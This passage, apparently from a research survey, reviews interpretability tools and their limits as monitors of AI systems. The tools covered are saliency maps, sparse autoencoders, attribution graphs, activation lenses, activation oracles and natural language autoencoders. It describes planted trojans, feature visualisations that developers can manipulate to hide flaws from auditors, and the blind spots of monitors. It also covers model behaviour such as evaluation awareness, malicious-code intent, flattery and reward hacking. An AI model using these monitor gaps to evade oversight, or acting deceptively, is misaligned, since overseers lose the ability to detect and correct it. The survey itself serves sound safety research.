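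When the researchers randomised the network's layers, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps barely did. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several groups of layers, but the map's positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones.

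For gradient × input, part of the reason is that the method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If an image has a black background whose pixels have a value of zero, the product there is also zero, so the map shows the outline of the object whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that even an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures similar to some saliency maps.

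They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. These networks couldn't have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. Someone who expected the networks to rely on the digit could easily have taken this as confirmation.

Other researchers argued that these tests were too harsh on some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images used. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that,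 among the methods it tested, all those that don't alter the gradients were sensitive to the weights.

The replies weaken the case for rejecting guided backpropagation outright, but they don't remove the main concern. The two-object test shows that a map can be right when the researcher designs the image to have a clear answer. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself notes that nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an unfamiliar network. Passing a randomisation test also shows only that a map depends on the network, not that a person will draw the right conclusion from it.

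Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one form of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input in some networks, so it could have the same weakness. The horse result doesn't depend on this, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag from a horse picture and pasted it onto a picture of a car, and the classifier's answers changed as predicted.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

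A more demanding test is to train a network with a known flaw and see whether the pictures reveal it. In 2022 Adebayo and different colleagues did this with image classifiers that relied on artificial shortcuts. The explanations were often ineffective when the user didn't already know the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. A saliency map can show that the background matters, but not which property of it. Some maps also suggested that a network was using a shortcut when it wasn't.

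This may be why the copyright tag was such a favourable case. It was small, visible, separate from the horse and in a predictable place, so a map could mark it clearly and a person could recognise it as irrelevant.

In 2023 Casper and colleagues built a benchmark by planting 12 flaws, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. Each made the network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared, such as a small patch, a particular visual style or an ordinary object. They tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger, which is much easier than finding one from scratch, but the methods still regularly failed to identify it. They also tested seven methods that generate images, as feature visualisation does, and don't need an example of the trigger. Planted triggers may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise naturally, and the same uncertainty applies to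 audits of language models with planted flaws.

Geirhos and colleagues showed in the same year that feature visualisation can be manipulated. They altered networks so that the optimised images showed patterns of their choice, while the networks still processed ordinary photographs normally. This is possible because optimised images look very different from photographs, so a network can process the two separately. A developer could in principle use this to hide a flaw from an auditor.

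Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process optimised images along different paths from photographs, so the pictures can be misleading without any tampering. Checking what the pictures suggest against photographs, as Olah and colleagues did, is therefore a better safeguard than relying on most developers having no reason to tamper with their networks in this way. Labels for the learned features of language models need similar checks.

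### Saliency maps and agents since 2024

Researchers still use saliency maps, and some now run the randomisation test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier that produces its own maps. Randomising HiT's layers one after another produced maps that had little in common with the originals, although the similarity was greater on one of the two measures used. This is evidence that the maps depend on what HiT has learned, but it doesn't show whether they would help someone find an unknown shortcut.

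*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Grad-CAM and relevance propagation to compare five agents that play CoinRun. Maps from these methods can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level unless researchers also move the coin.

Varying the training levels can prevent the failure as well as reveal it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

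This works only if the developers know which goals to separate, or can find levels that separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods for this purpose. One of its test games rewards agents for opening chests, each of which requires a key. A level with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguishes an agent that pursues only chests from one that also pursues keys for their own sake, because both need to collect all the keys. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that also pursues keys takes long detours to collect keys it doesn't need.

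Researchers have started to study larger agents with methods from language model research. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) notes that techniques designed for image classifiers often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning, as Hilton and colleagues had found. It therefore uses methods developed and tested mainly on text to examine an agent that plays Minecraft.

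## Splitting a language model's activations into features

The methods used on image classifiers don't transfer neatly to language models. Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so researchers mostly look for real text that activates part of the network. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually study the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions.

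### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the adjustments b are learned. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. The list z is usually much longer than x, which gives the autoencoder room for more features than the activation has numbers. Training minimises

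L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant, λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Without this term, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation from hundreds of features, and the individual features would not have to be interpretable.

Suppose a model is processing the last word of "In Paris, the old bridge", and its activation is (6.1, 4, 1.2, 1.4). An autoencoder with ten features might set seven of them to zero and rebuild the activation from the other three:

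| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Paris | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Old things | 2 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| Sum | 10 | | (6, 4, 1.2, 1.6) |

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and leaving out the "old things" feature would raise it to 3.49. If λ is 2, leaving out the feature lowers the loss from 20.05 to 19.41, even though the bridge's age is lost. The choice of λ therefore affects which details a researcher sees.

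The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of 5, and the autoencoder estimates that strength as z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ at 2, the autoencoder's estimate is 4. Many recent autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths. But K is the same for every token, regardless of how much the model is representing there.

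Researchers also have to choose the number of features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which covers its early work from 2023, compares this choice to turning a knob that changes the resolution. A small set of features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large set reveals subtler properties. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet.

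### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions without names, so researchers name each one by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages where the feature is strongest. In one example that Peng and colleagues reproduce, a feature responds to a passage about Constantinople, to the French "l'empire d'Orient" and to a Spanish phrase about the Eastern Roman emperor. The label "Byzantine Empire" is convincing because these passages share a subject but few words. Another feature, trained on news headlines, is labelled "Protests or actions of dissent". It responds to "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?", but also to a headline about "the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", which might not involve a protest.

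There are too many features to label by hand, so researchers show a language model some passages where a feature is strong and some where it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. To check the resulting label, they have a language model mark which passages in a new set contain the concept, and compare these marks with the feature's actual values. If a feature labelled "protests" is active in nearly all the passages about protests but also in hundreds of others, the label is too narrow and gets a low score.

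A label based on the passages that activate a feature does not describe how the feature affects the model's output. Steering can reveal this effect. When Anthropic raised the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into its responses whatever the subject. Researchers can also estimate which tokens a feature makes more likely by multiplying its direction by the matrix that produces the model's output scores. The label suggested by a feature's effects can differ from the one suggested by the passages. For example, a feature that is strongest on the word "New" might mainly make "York" more likely.

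Websites such as Neuronpedia put this evidence on one page per feature. A typical page shows the automatic label, the passages that activate the feature most strongly (with each token shaded by the feature's strength), a histogram of its strengths across the collection, and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Some pages also include passages that activate the feature only moderately, which are a useful check because the few strongest examples may be much more alike than the thousands of others that activate it.

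### Drawing how features produce an answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model combines features to answer a question, which a feature page doesn't show. Its nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. Its arrows show how much each node raises or lowers another.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that read the activation at one layer and predict what the network adds at that layer or later ones. They also held fixed where the model's attention went on the prompt, so that the effect of one feature on the next became a simple multiplication:

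influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of feature s, and wₛₜ is the amount that each unit of s adds to the input of t.

In one example, the model has to complete "36+59=". It doesn't add the digits from right to left as people learn to do at school. One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the total. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they favour 95. With invented numbers, the last step might look like this:

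| Possible answer | From "ends in 5" | From "roughly 92" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
| 92 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 95 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 6 |

When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. This was not necessarily a lie, because the model may have learned to explain addition from human writing and to do addition from a different part of its training, without being able to report how it does it. But its explanation was clearly wrong, and its activations showed how it had computed the answer.

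A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoders only approximate it. Researchers therefore test the important arrows by suppressing or replacing features in the original model. The approximation can be rough. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained transcoders to study how a model compares numbers. Its best transcoder-based version of the model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time, which Goodfire describes as consistent with Anthropic's results. The graphs include extra nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, but nobody can read these nodes as concepts. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

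Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method is also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and an agent that sabotages a task may produce many thousands of words.

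### When a plausible label is wrong

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear meaning that mostly reflects the dataset. For individual neurons in BERT, they collected the top-activating sentences from each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset had a different theme or none. The same thing happened with combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

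The label a feature gets can depend on the dataset used to find its top examples, partly because a network gives similar sentences similar activations and any one dataset covers only some kinds of sentence. Suppose a direction gives a reading of about 2 for dates, 3 for song titles and 5 for threats. In an encyclopaedia, which contains many song titles and hardly any threats, the top examples would all be song titles. An auditor would label the direction "songs" and dismiss it. This is a serious problem for detecting alignment failures, since an ordinary dataset may lack the text that would reveal one. Larger and more varied datasets help, but a feature labelled from web pages could still mean something else when the model is working as an agent inside a company's software.

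To test whether good labels depend on what a model has learned, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights in 2025. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* reports that the autoencoders and automatic labelling seemed to work just as well on these models as on trained ones. This is possible because even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "bridge" and a labeller can describe it correctly. A high labelling score therefore shows that the description fits the text, but not that the model has learned the concept or uses it. Tests with randomised networks revealed the same weakness in some saliency maps.

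The list of features also depends on the random values an autoencoder starts from. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only these starting values. In one comparison, on a layer of Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Features that appear in one run and not another may still describe real patterns. But neither run can give a complete list of the model's concepts, and an auditor who finds no feature for deception could have found one with different starting values.

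A feature with a good label may still be inactive when it should be active. One cause is what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents the word "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words starting with L and one for lions. Using both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. If the autoencoder instead learns a single "lion" feature pointing along the sum, that feature needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the activation is rebuilt equally well. The "starts with L" feature then stays at zero for "lion" but activates normally for "lamp" and "lemon". Its top examples would all fit the label, because the exceptions never appear among them. A feature for lying could likewise stay inactive for one common type of lie.

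The features don't capture all the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by replacing the activations with versions rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time. Replacing them at just one layer usually made the model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Published scores often hid this, because a small rise in average error can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Bushnaq also points out that an autoencoder might miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the error only slightly. Rarely used features would contribute least to the average, and a disposition to deceive might well be one of them.

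### Comparisons with simple probes

These problems could matter little in practice if features still made better detectors, and there were good reasons to hope they would. A classifier built on features has to choose among ready-made concepts, so it might be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn a shortcut such as writing style, especially when examples are few or labels are wrong.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, and another on the strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features at the same place. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, and with wrong labels. According to Peng and colleagues,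 the classifier trained on features did not outperform the one trained on activations in any of these settings. It did better on some individual tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't find a way to combine the two that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods.

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) ran a similar test, using 500 concepts and synthetic texts that either did or didn't contain them. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. The paper also tested ways to make the model mention a chosen concept in a fluent and relevant answer. Prompting and further training both did this better than raising the strength of a feature.

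Google DeepMind's comparison in March 2025 was closer to a safety application. Its interpretability team trained detectors for harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The results were:

| Detector | Training data | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| A single feature | Poor | Poor |
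| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations generalised worse than the same probe trained on the originals. This suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent, not just that the team had chosen the wrong features.

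Peng and colleagues give the same explanation in general terms. The features are computed from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks, and in practice they contain less. Feature-based detectors don't necessarily do worse as a result, because discarding irrelevant details can help a classifier. The three comparisons suggest that this benefit usually doesn't outweigh the loss, though it was reasonable to expect that it would.

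After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says he spent the first half of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores for reconstructing activations and didn't learn much from it. He thinks the useful change was to ask what the technique could do on a task with an objective measure of success.

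### The case for using features to discover concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, a researcher starts with a concept and wants to act on it. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher is looking for a concept that answers a question, such as "What do the responses that people prefer have in common?" The concept may already be known to science, as long as the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

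Movva and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text. To find out what makes people click on headlines, they train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and label them automatically. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

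The same approach has found problems in data used to train language models. Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which of two responses people choose. In some of the data, people tended to choose toxic responses and reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer who trained a model on this data could have unintentionally taught it to be toxic. This is good evidence that open-ended search is useful, because few people would think to test whether their raters favour toxic answers.

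Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features were active for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it". This showed that the model was planning the end of the line, and experiments that changed these features confirmed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later used a different method and found signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6, so the result isn't just a product of the original transcoders.

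Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. If the feature missed half of the relevant headlines, this test would correct for that. A monitor has no such second step, so it misses everything the feature misses.

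This argument applies only to false leads, because a check can reject a bad hypothesis but can't recover a concept for which the autoencoder never learned a feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. Such gaps are tolerable in a study of headlines, where any true hypothesis is useful, but much less so in an audit meant to find the most dangerous thing about a model.

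There are other reasons to be cautious about the proposed division of labour. Several of its proponents also developed the method for generating hypotheses, so their best evidence isn't independent. That work also had a number to predict, such as clicks, which made it easy to choose among thousands of features, but an auditor looking for an unknown failure may have no such number. Kantamneni and colleagues did test autoencoders on some discovery tasks, including finding misleading correlations and bad labels in datasets. The autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simpler methods then achieved similar results.

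The evidence against using features as detectors is stronger than the evidence for preferring them for discovery. The detection comparisons cover hundreds of concepts and come from three groups, while the successes in discovery are a smaller number of quite different case studies. These case studies show that features can point researchers to true and unexpected facts about models and data. Testing whether features do so more often than other methods would require a direct comparison on models with known flaws.

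Peng and colleagues do not treat the distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones as absolute. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they say that features may also be useful for acting on known concepts, and cite increasingly positive results, particularly when cost matters. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider detection and steering the most important problems. On that view, being good at discovery does little to make up for weaker results on those two tasks.

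### Newer results and changing priorities

*Methodological disaster zone* (2026) discusses a reply to AxBench titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The disagreement may arise because AxBench chose the feature that best predicted when a concept was present in text, which isn't necessarily the one that makes a model write about it. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) uses a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. Better ways to choose features could therefore overturn the steering results without changing the detection results.

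In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questions whether researchers need sparse autoencoders at all. He argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from GoogLeNet, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the network's architecture and weak tools. He finds that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data.

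Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity. If he is right, researchers could study the network's own neurons instead of training a second network to split their activations into features. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and *I Can See Everything*, a review of his essay and the reactions to it, warns that the figure is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Interpretability researchers were also less impressed than many people outside the field. Neurons that appear to have one main function would still need to be tested for the problems found in features, such as labels that don't hold up on a different dataset.

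Two of the leading teams have changed their aims. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Google DeepMind's move, announced in December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had "historically" focused mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but had shifted substantially over the previous year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly about urgency, such as the need to establish what a model was "thinking" during a security incident. He doesn't claim that full decomposition is impossible, so the shift is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than the comparisons with probes are.

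*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with the change, arguing that the original goal remains viable and that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks work. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on when several explanations fit the same behaviour.

Anthropic has also kept using and developing sparse autoencoders. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that works on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation instead of on single tokens. This could suit audits better, since a plan to deceive someone usually spans many tokens. Auditors have compared features before and after further training to find what changed. Anthropic also examined features related to concealment and guilt in Claude Mythos Preview.

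Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a limit of sparse autoencoders that better training wouldn't remove. A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of features from a fixed set, and someone then has to interpret each feature. A list such as "user", "test" and "suspicion" might mean that the model suspects the user is testing it, or that the user suspects a test has gone wrong. Unlike a sentence, the list doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other.

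## Turning activations into readable text

A list of features leaves a person to work out how the concepts fit together, so researchers have also tried to turn activations directly into words. The simplest method is the logit lens, which reuses the last step of the model itself. To choose its next word, a transformer multiplies the final layer's activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this step to an activation h from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

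logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally does before this step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. When the model is halfway through processing "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might already be near the top.

The logit lens works only if the middle layer represents words the same way as the final layer. Take a model with two-dimensional activations and no rescaling, where the output direction is (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". Suppose its later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (0, 2) then becomes (2, 0), and the model answers "Paris". The logit lens skips the swap and gives "Rome" a probability of 88%.

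It can also miss concepts that aren't candidates for the next word. If a model is about to write that a test passed, the top token may be "passed", even if the activation encodes that the test failed.

### Words a model is ready to say

A team at Anthropic developed a method that addresses both problems, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

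J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the layers that the logit lens skips. In the example above, it would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, so the lens would correctly give "Paris" 88%. Including later tokens lets the lens pick up words the model might eventually output. Averaging over prompts separates the model's general readiness to mention a concept from how it is using that concept in one context.

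When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens produced words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it produced the next number instead. On other prompts, the lens produced words for a bug in some code and for the function of a protein that the model had seen only as a raw sequence.

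Some of the words are directly relevant to alignment. The lens produced "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, and "leverage" and "manipulation" in some safety tests where neither word appeared in the model's output. A monitor could search for words like these without needing a trained probe for each one.

Experiments also suggest that models use these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement.

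Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of representations to the global workspace, which in neuroscientific theory makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the results don't settle that question.

The comparison also points to a limit of the method. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, so the lens might show nothing if a bad disposition worked automatically, without the model being ready to talk about it. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that are single tokens. Like a list of features, its output can include a word such as "trick" without showing who is tricking whom.

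### Asking a second model about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences. It might be asked, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Its training data comes from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. In one, the user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it is trained to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes.

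In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. The researchers insert activations into its prompt where word vectors would normally go. According to Anthropic's summary, also called *Activation Oracles*, some of the training consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. In another task, which needs no human labels, the oracle receives one activation and has to produce the text that came before or after it. The researchers also included open-ended questions like those in *LatentQA*. Training took only 90 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 70 billion parameters.

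*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites August 2026 work by Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce on scaling oracles to models with a trillion parameters. A larger oracle may read activations better, but it is presumably also better at guessing an answer from the question alone.

Guessing is a problem because the oracle is itself a capable language model. If a researcher asks whether an activation shows that the model thinks the user is Russian, the question already suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, one of their oracles invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

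One partial remedy is to vary the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses an oracle to judge whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed. For example, the score for "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment" might be −1.0 when "deployment" comes last and 1.6 when "evaluation" does. The oracle favours the last option, and averaging the two results to get 0.3 cancels out that preference. But both versions still reveal to the oracle that the question is about evaluation.

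A stronger test is to ask the question without supplying an activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) did this in an experiment on Chinese models, and the answers were as good as those given with the activation, or better. In another experiment, a model was given simple sums and an oracle was asked which number the model was about to write. The oracle gave the same made-up numbers whatever the sum was, even for 1+1.

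*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a paper version of this work, describes another way an oracle can seem better than it is. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby text, so they can recover roughly what the text said and paraphrase it, which the paper calls text inversion. If a user has written about hiding evidence, an oracle might answer that the model is thinking about concealment without having detected anything about the model's own intentions, or anything else that isn't already in the transcript.

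These studies tested particular oracles, mostly small ones, so they don't show that the approach can't work. Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Building better activation oracles*, set out to reduce false answers and answers too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove random errors, but not a wrong number that the oracle gives every time. Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In that paper's experiments with steered oracles, the confidence they stated in words was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

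An oracle can also fail to report something that is in the activation. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues built an oracle from each of two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed the fixation of the model it was built from, and 20 models trained to keep a secret word showed the same pattern. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also studies such blind spots, and distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words. These blind spots are a problem for audits because developers usually make an oracle from the model they are auditing, and may not have a version they know to be safe.

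*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests an alternative to reading activations separately. It trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer, and checks the answers against what the model does. The observer detected behaviours such as flattery and reward hacking with an average AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.83 for a separate model reading the transcript and 0.78 for asking the original model follow-up questions. It also did better than other models trained on the same data, so access to the model's own weights seems to help. However, the paper acknowledges that the observer may have learned only to predict behaviour. The study covers one model, and one of its tests has only 40 items.

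### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and nobody has a list of correct answers about what a model's activations represent. A natural language autoencoder can be trained without such a list. It describes an activation without being asked a particular question, and it is trained on how well another model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

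The system uses three copies of a language model. The first is the target, whose parameters stay fixed and whose activations the researchers want to understand. The second, the activation verbaliser, receives one of these activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the activation reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the layer under study. It takes the description as input, and a final linear step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

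If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

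Training can't start from this loss because the verbaliser has never had a middle-layer activation in its prompt and at first writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut off passages at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They gave the same passages to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This supervised start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

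Reinforcement learning then improves both models. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and each one earns a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and the verbaliser tries two descriptions:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comic poem about a rabbit | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
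| A comic poem about the sea | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The training step makes descriptions like the first more likely and ones like the second less likely. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates from both descriptions closer to h. The actual reward is a logarithmic version of this one, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from changing too much from its starting point.

This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders the researchers evaluated. Others have achieved similar results on open models. For example, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53% to about 78%. Even at 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation. As with sparse autoencoders, the missing part could include something rare but important that has little effect on the average.

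The method takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation then needs a description of several hundred tokens, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Probes are therefore much more suitable for continuous monitoring.

### Hidden codes and false claims

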